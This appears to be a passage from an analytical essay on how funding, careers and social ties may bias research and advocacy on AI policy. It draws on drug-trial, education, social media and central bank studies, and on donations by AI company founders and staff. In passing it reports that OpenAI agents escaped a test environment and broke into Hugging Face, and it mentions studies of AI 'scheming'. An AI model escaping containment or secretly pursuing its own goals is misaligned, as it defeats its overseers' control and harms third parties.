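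Much of the effect seems to come from the suppression of trial results. Oostrom had data on 77 unpublished trials, and adding each of them once reduced the effect by 20 per cent. There are probably many more, since she could find results for only 23 per cent of a set of registered trials. Allowing for the missing ones reduced the effect by 50 to 90 per cent, depending on the assumptions, with large margins of error. Differences in recorded features such as dose, trial length and patients' age explained only about 4 per cent of the effect, though the confidence interval reached 45 per cent. The effect also shrank after 2005, when leading journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. That fits suppression too, although other reporting rules changed around the same time.

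Industry-funded studies sometimes find a product less effective than other studies do. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports this pattern in animal studies of statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol. A plausible reason is that a company at that stage still has to decide whether to pay for human trials. Oostrom puts the average cost of a late-stage trial at $35 million, so overestimating a drug's benefits early could be expensive. A frontier AI developer might likewise want accurate tests of whether its next model will fail when customers use it, but be less keen on accurate tests of whether self-regulation works.

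### Developers who test their own programmes

Advocates often judge strategies they designed themselves, and the closest parallel comes from education research. In *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (2020), Wolf, Morrison and colleagues compared studies that a programme's developer had carried out or paid for with independent studies. All of them came from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government collection of education research that has passed a quality check. Within the same programme, effects were 1.7 times as large in the developer studies.

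Because the developer and independent studies evaluated the same programme, its quality can't explain the difference in their results. But the comparison is small. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, described an earlier draft with 96 independent and 73 developer studies, in which only 18 programmes had both kinds. Nobody randomly assigned evaluators to programmes, either. Developers may train teachers better than an ordinary school would, in which case the larger effect in their studies is real but schools that buy the programme won't get it. Similarly, an AI regulation could work better in its first year, if the people who designed it supervised it, than it would later under others.

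Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers withhold disappointing results, but said the cause of the gap isn't clear. An independent evaluator usually works for a government or foundation that expects a report whatever the outcome. A developer that dislikes the outcome can withhold the report or publish it without the worst findings. Wolf suspects that some developers call a failed trial a "pilot" and leave it unpublished. Withholding is harder to establish in education than in medicine, where Oostrom could use regulators' files and trial registries.

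Study design can also favour a developer's product. Wolf told The Hechinger Report about a developer study that dropped some pupils from the treatment group after they had been randomly assigned to it. Developers also often write their own tests, which may fit what the programme teaches better than what pupils need to know. The Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021) reports that, in 645 education studies reviewed by Cheung and Slavin, effects were roughly twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent ones. Wolf thinks there is some fraud, but her explanation for most developers is that they have worked hard on their products and believe in them.

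The choice of statistical threshold can have a similar effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to a study in which Meta's researchers looked for benefits to well-being and accepted results with p < 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce a result that strong less than 10 per cent of the time. Researchers who worked with Meta on the 2020 US election looked for possible harms, and corrected for the number of things they tested. They estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 per cent, but the correction raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, so they did not count the result as significant. Correcting in this way is good practice, but a p-value of 0.076 would have counted as an effect under the threshold Meta used for benefits.

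### How a field can mislead when every paper is sound

In all these cases the funder influenced the answer to a question, but it may be easier to influence which questions researchers ask. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft recent enough that the journals' rules required disclosure. A paper had a tie if at least one author had worked for one of these companies, received its money or collaborated with its employees.

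They found such ties for 49 per cent of the papers, but a reader could have identified them from the paper itself in only 20 per cent. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had ties. These figures don't mean that half of the research is biased. Collaboration was the most common tie, a paper counted if just one author had a tie, and only 21 per cent of all authors had any. But public records also miss many ties. When the researchers checked journal editors' CVs, they found that public sources revealed only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded the editors.

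The researchers then grouped the papers by the literature they cited. Roughly half of the papers on mental health, political behaviour and the analysis of social networks had ties, as expected if ties were unrelated to topic. Ties were more common in research on the sharing of misinformation, which often tests how people respond to false headlines, and less common in research on platform dynamics, which is more likely to reveal harms caused by the platform itself.

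Suppose false news spreads partly because people share things carelessly and partly because an algorithm promotes whatever gets attention. A company pays for experiments on careless sharing, and all of their findings are correct. A minister who reads the literature finds far more papers about users than about algorithms, and decides to fund lessons in media literacy. Peer review could not have prevented this, because reviewers look at one paper at a time and each paper is sound. Food companies may have had a similar effect on research into obesity and diabetes. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a study of projects they sponsored, 40 per cent of which dealt with lack of exercise and 10 per cent with highly processed food.

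In AI policy, a legislator could read ten accurate reports on how a pause would slow dangerous research and none on how developers might evade the pause.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether tech companies cause the pattern by changing what researchers study or just support people who already had suitable interests. They also can't rule out that companies simply choose the best researchers. Papers with industry ties got about twice the attention of other papers, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79 per cent of the industry support, measured in years. Both results would be expected if funded groups prosper and others fade, as in Holman and Bruner's simulation, but also if companies seek out people who are already prominent.

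Court documents from October 2026 give some direct evidence of intent. *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* (O'Connor, 2026) describes internal messages that emerged in a lawsuit over harm to children. Meta's lawyers had stopped researchers from studying young people's mental health on its platforms, and the researchers asked whether a study limited to positive outcomes would be approved. Staff also planned to propose a review to the National Academies and "greatly shape the nature of the questions". O'Connor co-wrote the social media study and is a critic of the industry, but Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* also reports that the company rejected internal attempts to study effects on teenagers' health. The plans don't show that any published finding changed. They also look more like strategy than incentive bias, since the researchers apparently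 wanted to study possible harms.

A conclusion that suits a company doesn't show that the company paid for it. In *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation* (2026), Odgers, a psychologist, responds to press suggestions that Meta had paid for her criticism of a book linking social media to anxiety in children. She says that Meta doesn't fund her research and never approached her about her public statements.

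### Which study can identify which route

| Study | What it can identify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | Whether sponsored studies have better results, and whether their conclusions match those results | Better products, weak competitors and unpublished trials could all explain the better results |
| Oostrom | The sponsor's effect when the drugs are the same, and roughly how much of it comes from suppression | Design choices that nobody recorded, and comparisons that no company wanted to make |
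| Wolf and colleagues | The developer's effect when the programme is the same | The shares due to suppression, design and better teaching |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) | Which topics go with industry ties | Whether money changed the topics, and whether any single finding is biased |
| Holman and Bruner | That survival alone can mislead a field | How often this happens |

None of these ratios can be used as an estimate for AI policy. Oostrom needed many trials of the same two drugs, and no government has tried an international pause. Drug researchers also have standard scales for measuring whether patients improve, and public registries that list trials before anyone knows the results. A think tank that estimates compliance with a treaty usually has neither, so its funder probably has more room to influence the answer, and outsiders have fewer ways to notice.

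## Who pays for AI policy advocacy and how the money could shape it

Most of the large known payments for AI policy advocacy in the United States come from people who made their fortunes in technology, including the founders, staff and investors of AI companies. Legislators can look up many of these payments, but finding out whether the money changed anyone's beliefs is much harder, and most claims that it did are inferences.

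### Foundations and pledges

The largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Nearly all of its money has come from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. According to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Coefficient Giving has directed about $7 billion since 2014 and expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, though about half of that will go to global health charities.

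In an October 2025 post called "AI safety and security need more funders", Coefficient acknowledged that its size is a problem. *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, a March 2026 Transformer article, quotes Coefficient's admission that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and its appeal to others to correct its blind spots. A group may close if the funder that supplies most of the field's money misjudges it. With ten funders of similar size, the group could still get money from those that judged it correctly.

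Some of this money pays for oversight of AI companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Coefficient had awarded Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, defended this kind of arrangement, arguing that governments move more slowly than philanthropy and that AI companies shouldn't regulate themselves.

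Gifts from AI wealth could soon far exceed Coefficient's. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to donate 80 per cent of their wealth. Transformer valued the pledges at $37.8 billion in March, using Forbes's estimate that each founder owned about 1.8 per cent of a company then worth $380 billion. By September, Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) put Anthropic's value at close to $1 trillion. If the founders' percentages haven't changed, each pledge is now worth 0.8 × 1.8 per cent × $1 trillion, or about $14 billion, and the seven together are worth about $100 billion. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because companies usually issue new shares when they raise money, which shrinks existing owners' percentages. The donations also depend on the founders keeping their promise and the shares holding their value.

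The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns part of OpenAI, plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. The Next Web also reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together hold about $370 billion in charitable assets. Paying out 10 per cent of that each year would mean $37 billion a year, more than 18 times what Coefficient expects to give in 2026. Most of it may go to medicine or poverty relief, but even 1 per cent for AI policy would be $370 million a year.

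### Super PACs and donors without names

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it acts independently of candidates and parties. It has to name its donors. A 501(c)(4), a kind of nonprofit named after a section of the tax code, mainly campaigns on issues and doesn't have to name its donors. This difference allows what critics call dark money. A donor who wants to stay anonymous can give $1 million to a 501(c)(4), which passes it to a super PAC, and the super PAC's filing will list only the nonprofit.

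Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and dark money groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. It presents the gifts as one industry's effort to buy influence. But it lists both Anthropic and the leaders and investors of OpenAI, who have been funding opposite sides of the fight over AI policy.

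*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports a narrower total of $79 million, spent by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. This total counts what groups spent on particular races, while the other counts what donors gave.

Leading the Future is the bigger of the two main networks. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna reportedly promised $50 million but gave only half (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). After OpenAI's staff revolted, Brockman reportedly told them he had no plans to give the other $25 million (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m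 donation*).

Other backers also became less enthusiastic. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future's third-quarter filing listed no new donations, and that an aide to Ron Conway, another early donor, said Conway regretted giving. The network had launched with about $100 million in announced backing and ended the elections with just over $20 million.

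Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, in February 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, on the condition that the group doesn't use the money to influence any candidate's election. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to the network's super PACs.

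The condition on Anthropic's gift has less effect than it seems to if the nonprofit has other income. A group that had planned to spend $5 million from other donors on public education could use a restricted gift to pay for that instead, then spend the $5 million on elections without breaking its promise. No public document shows that Public First Action did this, but it did send money to super PACs.

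Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* concluded that at least $5.5 million of that money came from undisclosed donors. The nonprofit had passed that much to its super PACs, and its only publicly known donor was Anthropic, whose gift it couldn't use for elections. By contrast, Leading the Future's super PACs named all their donors, although the network also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that doesn't have to disclose its donors.

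Leading the Future has been less open about where its money goes. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Intercept, which found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint in May alleging that this breaks the rules on naming the consultants and advertisers a campaign pays. Leading the Future has said its tactics are legal, and the Federal Election Commission doesn't have enough members to rule on the complaint. Outsiders can therefore see who funds Leading the Future but not all the firms it hired, and they can't see all the donors to the other network.

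Many smaller donors have joined the safety side. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on races by mid-October. These contributors include researchers at OpenAI and Redwood, and a newer group backed by tech workers, Guardrails Alliance, which had raised $11.7 million. Some gave because of Leading the Future. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi he stepped in because he feared a rich and ruthless group would frighten politicians into silence.

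That fear had some basis in the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Public records show the spending, but not how many other candidates decided to avoid the subject because of it. Candidates who keep quiet for this reason haven't changed their minds about AI, though they may later.

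Groups on both sides also pay for evidence. Guardrails Alliance commissioned a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, and about three-quarters said an AI super PAC's support would make them less likely to vote for a candidate. The result may well be accurate, since most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. But Guardrails Alliance campaigns against candidates backed by AI super PACs, and would have had little reason to publicise the opposite result.

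### The funding-capture argument

Some critics worry that wealth from AI companies will weaken the groups that are supposed to hold those companies to account. They don't need to accuse anyone of dishonesty. Their argument has four premises:

1. The staff of a frontier developer grow rich from its shares.
2. They fund groups that judge the developer.
3. They prefer groups whose work is compatible with the developer's business.
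4. Those groups come to depend on the money and lose the capacity to reach conclusions that the donors wouldn't welcome.

If all four are true, a favourable report from one of these groups should reassure a legislator less than it would if the money came from elsewhere.

Few dispute that Anthropic's staff are getting rich. In February 2026 the company allowed current and former employees to sell up to $6 billion of their shares, and it plans to list on the stock market. How much employees will give away is less certain. David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give modestly at first because they are busy, but he expected Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually.

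Some of the evidence that Anthropic employees will fund groups that judge the company comes from Anthropic. In February it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models. The new version recommends that leading companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, then wrote in an online post that many employees belong to the same social circles as AI safety researchers, and that they "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might act as external reviewers.

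Karnofsky's own history shows how closely AI policy funders and AI companies can be connected. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic, and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders. A reviewer that owned Anthropic shares would plainly have a financial interest in the company. It's less clear whether the rule would exclude a reviewer whose largest donors owned shares.

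But employees can give to other causes, and reviewers can refuse their money. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, does accept money from large AI developers. Transformer also found that three nonprofits, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI, had no published policy on donations from the staff of frontier developers, though this doesn't show that they receive any. Redwood's grant came from a Facebook fortune, so it isn't an example of what the critics fear. It shows only that a grant from a single donor can support an organisation that investigates a frontier developer.

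The claim about donors' preferences has the least evidence, since most of the money hasn't arrived. Critics see motivated reasoning in Karnofsky's post, where he argued for helping "companies do more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". He may instead have concluded that companies won't accept anything that slows them down, which someone with no shares could also conclude.

Donors also disagree with one another, sometimes inside the same company. While OpenAI's president was funding Leading the Future, OpenAI researchers were giving to its opponents, and staff pressure helped stop his second donation. This is good evidence that employees don't simply fund whatever suits their company's leaders. Anthropic's staff haven't faced such a clear test. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave to Public First's super PACs, but the company supports that network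 too. A gift to a group that wants Anthropic to stop building frontier models would be more revealing.

Disagreement among donors weakens the effect but may not remove it. Suppose 100 employees give equal amounts. Sixty fund only work compatible with their company's plans, and the other forty split their gifts equally between compatible work and work that would restrict the company. The compatible work still gets 80 per cent of the money. Holman and Bruner's simulation showed how a funding imbalance like this can mislead a field without changing any researcher's mind.

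The last premise, about dependence, raises the question of when ordinary support becomes capture. People usually fund what they believe in. A donor who thinks mosquito nets save lives gives to a charity that distributes them, and nobody concludes that the donor has captured the charity. It's reasonable to call support capture when the donor has a stake in what a group finds and the group couldn't survive publishing a finding the donor dislikes. As with any conflict of interest, the risk exists even if no such finding has come up.

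If an evaluator spends $10 million a year and gets $7 million of it from the staff of the company it evaluates, it would lose 35 per cent of its budget if it published a damaging report and those donors withdrew half of that money. It would probably have to dismiss researchers. An evaluator with the same budget that got only $2 million from such donors would lose 10 per cent. The donors may be more principled and stay, but the head of the first evaluator has to decide whether to publish before she knows what they will do.

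Other funders could reduce that dependence. Governments run their own safety institutes, though Berger says those in Britain and the United States have struggled to keep staff. Coefficient still has money that came from Facebook. Taking money from several AI fortunes helps less than it seems to, because some conclusions would hurt all of them. An evaluator funded equally by OpenAI's and Anthropic's shareholders could criticise either company without risking all its funding, but might find it hard to conclude that nobody should build the next generation of models.

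The Next Web adds that the budget for scrutinising AI companies would depend on what those companies are worth. If share prices halved, Ransohoff's $37 billion a year would fall to about $18.5 billion, perhaps just when investors were pressing the companies to cut costs. Even if donors never tried to influence a finding, this dependence would give evaluators a reason to hope that the boom continues.

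Dependence on a funder doesn't always silence a grantee. In one article, Transformer disclosed that Coefficient is its main funder, reported an accusation against Coefficient, and questioned the independence of nonprofits that Anthropic's staff might support. It also criticised Public First Action's secrecy. But none of these articles threatened anything essential to Coefficient, and a journalist who reports a dispute takes a smaller risk than an evaluator who concludes that a donor's company is dangerous.

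The Hugging Face investigation is also weaker evidence than it looks. Redwood helped produce a report about a serious failure at OpenAI, but Coefficient's closest personal ties are to people at Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. We can't infer from the report whether a grantee would be equally free to publish a similar one about Anthropic.

### The same argument for every camp

The argument also applies to groups that favour light regulation. People who expect to grow rich from investing in AI companies fund groups that tell legislators what regulation would do. They choose groups that think light regulation is safe, and those groups can't easily conclude otherwise. The funding is more direct here than in Anthropic's case, because Andreessen and Brockman both gave money straight to Leading the Future. Reuters notes that Andreessen's firm is an investor in OpenAI.

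The same objections apply here. Andreessen may have believed in light regulation before he had a stake in OpenAI, and funding what he believes in isn't capture. Conway's regret and Brockman's withdrawal show that these donors don't all agree. Leading the Future is openly a campaign, so it had no reputation for neutrality to lose. Capture matters more for a think tank or an educational nonprofit that takes money from the same people and then offers legislators an expert opinion.

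Leading the Future depended on a few donors, but groups respond to voters as well. Late in the campaign it spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim and Irwin see this as a sign of how far the group had strayed from its original mission, at a time when voters overwhelmingly wanted regulation. This support doesn't show that anyone at Leading the Future changed their mind about whether regulation is safe, because most of the group's late spending went to candidates who were likely to win anyway.

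Anthropic denies that the policies it is paying to promote serve its own interests. In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that effective governance "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". The transparency rules it supports would bring that scrutiny, since they would apply only to developers of the most powerful models, but they could still help Anthropic against its rivals. If Anthropic already publishes most of what a law would require, complying would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that publishes little. Anthropic also supports controls on exports of AI chips, which would hold back Chinese developers. The policies may still be good and Anthropic may be sincere, but the donation isn't clearly a sacrifice.

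A donor can create dependence without owning any shares. Many donors to the hypothetical pause campaign would leave if its director announced that a treaty was unsafe. She would lose her budget as surely as an evaluator whose donors held stock. Each camp has conclusions that would be expensive for it to reach:

| Camp | Who has a reason to pay | What they stand to gain or protect | A conclusion that could cost a group its funding |
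|---|---|---|---|
| Pause or treaty | Donors who fear catastrophe | A cause they have committed themselves to | A pause would push research into secret laboratories |
| Binding regulation | Safety foundations, Anthropic and its staff | The same cause, and for some donors a developer's shares | The rules wouldn't reduce the risk, or the developer should stop altogether |
| Safety-minded frontier development | The developer's investors and staff | The value of the company | The careful company is speeding up the race |
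| Open weights | Chipmakers and software companies | Sales to everyone who runs the models | Published weights help attackers more than defenders |
| Light regulation | AI investors and executives | Growth, and lower compliance costs | Voluntary safety measures fail |

The table shows incentives, and the evidence of actual payments varies. It is strong for the two election networks. For open weights, Nvidia has a clear interest because it sells the chips that run the models, and its head promoted the open letter, but neither fact shows that Nvidia paid an advocate.

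### Groups that funders passed over

Some advocates say funders have already used their money to exclude a point of view. Holly Elmore, who runs the pro-pause group PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer expected that PauseAI and MIRI, which wants an international halt, would also get little of the new money from Anthropic's shares.

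The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied Congress for strong safety laws, closed in 2025 because it couldn't raise enough money. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, had appealed for donations that May, saying its traditional funders wouldn't pay for it to continue. In a series of public posts, he argued that AI governance funders spend too much on research and too little on advocacy.

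A conflict of interest could explain these decisions, since Coefficient has the ties to Anthropic described above and a pause or a strict law could cost Anthropic a lot of money. But the evidence so far is that two groups didn't get money they wanted, which happens to most applicants for most grants. Overtly pro-industry groups such as the Abundance Institute probably won't get Anthropic-linked money either.

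Funders may have thought that public protest would turn AI safety into a partisan issue, or that a small lobbying group had little chance with Congress. They may have wanted the same laws but preferred another organisation to argue for them. The United States also heavily taxes private foundations' spending on lobbying, which makes research easier to fund. Applicants have a stake in how a rejection is explained, because it is more comfortable to believe that a funder was protecting a friend's company than that it thought their work was weak.

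By October 2026, safety donors were spending tens of millions of dollars on elections, so they had no general objection to political advocacy. A lasting, blanket preference for research therefore looks less likely to explain Coefficient's rejection of Elmore, although many of the donors were new and the public had become much more worried about AI. The election spending doesn't rule out a conflict of interest, because the biggest safety network supports rules that Anthropic says it wants. If Coefficient had funded other groups that wanted a pause but used quieter methods, a disagreement about tactics would be the better explanation. Elmore's accusation would also be weaker if funders with no ties to any developer had turned her down too.

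The effect on a legislator can be the same whichever explanation is right. When the Center for AI Policy closed, its staff stopped visiting congressional offices, while the groups that still had funding kept making their case.

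## How careers and social standing reward some conclusions

Donors can decide whether an organisation survives, but employers and colleagues decide who gets promoted and who feels welcome, and may reward some conclusions more than others. Nobody has a long record of what AI policy researchers concluded and how their careers went afterwards, but economists have compiled such a record for central banks.

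### Central banks judging their own policy

After the 2008 financial crisis, several central banks bought huge amounts of bonds to stimulate their economies, a policy called quantitative easing. Many of the economists who later studied its effects worked at central banks. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared 54 studies of these programmes in the United States, Britain and the euro area.

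The average study estimated that a programme raised output by 1.57 per cent at its peak. Papers written only by central bankers put the effect about 0.7 percentage points higher than papers written only by academics. All the central bank papers found a statistically significant effect on output, compared with half of the academic ones. Academics also had an incentive to report larger effects, since journals prefer strong results, but that should have narrowed the gap.

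To see whether careers might explain the gap, Fabo and colleagues sorted the central bankers' job titles into six ranks and looked at each author's next career update after a paper came out. Of the 33 updates, 19 were promotions, 4 were demotions and 10 involved no change in rank. Authors who had reported larger effects on output tended to advance further. An estimate one standard deviation higher went with a gain of about 0.6 of a rank, where a full rank is the step from economist to senior economist.

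But 33 cases are few, and the result is no longer statistically significant when the sample includes authors with no career update. The researchers reply that some of those authors may have out-of-date CVs. Estimates of the effect on inflation were not significantly related to promotion. It's also possible that unusually devoted employees both flatter the bank's policy and work long hours, and are promoted for the hours.

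Leaders of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, publicly opposed quantitative easing. If researchers lean towards their bosses' views, Bundesbank researchers should have found smaller effects than academics did. Their estimated effect on output was 0.88 percentage points smaller, but it came from only two papers, so this is little more than an anecdote. Fabo and colleagues also surveyed 24 central banks and found that managers at nine of them review every research paper before its release. Those managers could influence findings, but many may use the review only to catch mistakes.

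Selection could produce much of the same pattern. People who believe in government intervention may prefer to work at central banks, and sceptics of quantitative easing may have preferred the Bundesbank. Central bankers didn't rate their own bank's programme more highly than other banks' programmes, which fits selection better than loyalty to an employer. But few papers studied more than one programme, so the researchers could easily have missed a difference.

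In 2022 the economists Martin Weale and Tomasz Wieladek objected that a few very large estimates had too much influence on the comparison. An ordinary regression squares each error, so an estimate four points from the prediction counts sixteen times as much as one that is one point away. In a median regression, one of the methods they used instead, it counts only four times as much. With less weight on the outliers, the gap between central bankers and academics was no longer statistically significant. Central bankers still described their findings in more favourable language. Weale and Wieladek didn't use these methods to retest the result about careers.

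Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2023) replied in a brief also called *Fifty shades of QE*. They argued that the outliers came from competent, widely cited papers and shouldn't get less weight, just as a scientist who studies earthquakes shouldn't give less weight to the big ones. They also estimated the gap at many points in the distribution of estimates. It was positive throughout, at 0.77 percentage points at the 10th percentile and 1.87 at the 90th, but most of these gaps were statistically insignificant too.

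The reply is right that the outliers matter, because central bankers cited some of them in speeches to defend the policy, but that doesn't make their estimates typical. The evidence that an ordinary central bank paper favours the bank's policy is weak. The clearest difference is that central bankers wrote more of the papers with very large estimates. This may worry a legislator more than a slight bias across all the papers would, since advocates tend to bring the most striking report to a meeting.

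Both sides of the dispute had ties to central banks. Weale had helped to set interest rates at the Bank of England, and one of his studies had among the largest estimates. One of his opponents, Ľuboš Pástor, sits on the board of Slovakia's central bank. The European Central Bank published the original paper in its own series, so at least one central bank let researchers publicly question its research.

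### How a group rewards agreement

A small campaign may have no promotions to offer, but its staff still want their colleagues' respect. In the hypothetical pause campaign, colleagues applaud someone who defends a pause in a hostile interview, but give polite silence, and perhaps fewer invitations afterwards, to someone who spends a staff meeting listing ways to evade a treaty.

Suppose six of the fifteen staff privately doubt that a treaty would hold, and all six keep quiet. Each doubter sees fourteen colleagues who appear convinced, although five of them share her doubt. She may reasonably suspect that she has missed something, and so become more confident in a pause.

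Doubters are also more likely to leave. In a hypothetical organisation of 100 people, 70 think its policy is safe and 30 doubt it. If 10 per cent of the believers and 30 per cent of the doubters leave each year, and nobody replaces them, about 51 believers and 10 doubters remain after three years. Agreement has risen from 70 to 83 per cent without anyone changing their mind.

Colleagues also read the same reports and discuss them over lunch, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If n people make equally reliable estimates and the correlation between their errors is ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of

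n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. For fifteen people and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to 15 / 8, or about 1.9. On those assumptions, a legislator would learn slightly more from two strangers who had looked into the question separately than from all fifteen campaigners.

Applause and awkward silences can cause incentive bias because they reward some conclusions and penalize others. Departures cause a selection effect by changing who remains. Shared reading would make colleagues agree even if none of them cared what the others concluded, and changing anyone's pay would not fix that agreement.

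### Inside the frontier developers

The rewards for staying at a frontier developer are unusually large. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* puts the average stipend of a computer science PhD student at roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Employees often get shares too, and if the company's strategy is making the world less safe, that reflects badly on their work, their wealth and their colleagues' work.

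Some pressure comes from rules about publishing. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. A former researcher at the company also said that claims about how good AI will be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. Both accounts are anonymous and concern one company. If they are accurate, an honest researcher there could spend years gathering evidence mostly about AI's benefits.

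Someone who leaves an AI company may remain in its social circle. Transformer reports that almost any AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or partners at a frontier developer or in the same office. An evaluator who criticises a developer may have to face its employees at a party that weekend. The article's sources mostly thought people handled these conflicts in good faith. The closeness arose innocently, because for about a decade hardly anyone else took the subject seriously, and it lets people share findings quickly in a fast-moving field.

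Since AI companies now do much of the safety research, these ties could affect what the whole field believes. A legislator who asks AI safety experts how hard it is to control advanced AI will hear from many people whose employers need the answer to be "manageable". That answer may be right, and company researchers have the best access to the newest models, but any survey of the field will include many people with a stake in the result.

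Insularity can also lead researchers to exaggerate danger. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who worry about studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. A small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of these studies, and they already expected very powerful AI soon, so they may read too much into a model's odd behaviour.

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that researchers who wanted to make AI safe did much of the work that made it powerful. They planned to advance alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) faster than capabilities. Ngo thinks this plan was easy to abuse because a researcher has to imagine what would have happened without a project to show that it helps. So many scenarios are possible that one will nearly always justify the job she already wants.

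Ngo's main example is the "overhang" argument. An overhang is a stock of unused resources, such as computing power, that could let AI improve suddenly once someone used it. Some safety researchers argued that faster progress now would use up the overhang and make later progress slower and less dangerous. Ngo objects that people applied this argument to whatever they wanted to speed up, and assumed that something else would hold progress back later. As researchers found reasons to speed up one input after another, fewer inputs remained that could hold progress back.

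Ngo includes himself in the criticism, saying that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. When another researcher published a post about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, Ngo downvoted it, and he now thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He also recalls accepting the overhang argument from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power. Ngo concluded that Altman had lied about his motives, though Altman could also have changed his mind or seen no conflict between the argument and the plan.

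Admissions like these are better evidence than accusations, because Ngo knows more about his own motives than about Altman's. But people reinterpret their motives in hindsight, and Ngo now promotes a different approach to research that looks better if the old one was corrupt. Safety researchers might have advanced capabilities mainly because that was much easier than solving alignment. If so, the plan would have failed even if nobody had wanted prestige. Ngo isn't confident that the acceleration was bad for the world.

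A researcher who replied to Ngo pointed out how little credit people get for holding back. In early 2023 the researcher's group had several ideas for making language models more capable, but chose not to write them up and worked on theory instead. The group got no recognition for the papers it didn't publish, and it struggled to raise money and keep its staff. People who join a famous company and then leave in protest get far more attention than people who never joined.

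Another commenter answered that someone who really expects AI to kill everyone has a powerful selfish reason not to speed it up, since she couldn't enjoy a few million dollars if she were dead. This is a good argument against doing work that one believes is dangerous, but it does less to stop people from talking themselves out of that belief. As with voting, one person's mistake does her little harm, so she can easily conclude that her particular job is harmless. The first researcher expected this, and thought intelligence would only help people find cleverer justifications.

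In posts collected as *ricraz’s Shortform*, Ngo wrote that he would pay for research assistants with his own money, partly so as not to be "beholden to any external funders". This avoids pressure from a funder, but his friends and readers may still like some of his conclusions more than others.

### Moderates and radicals

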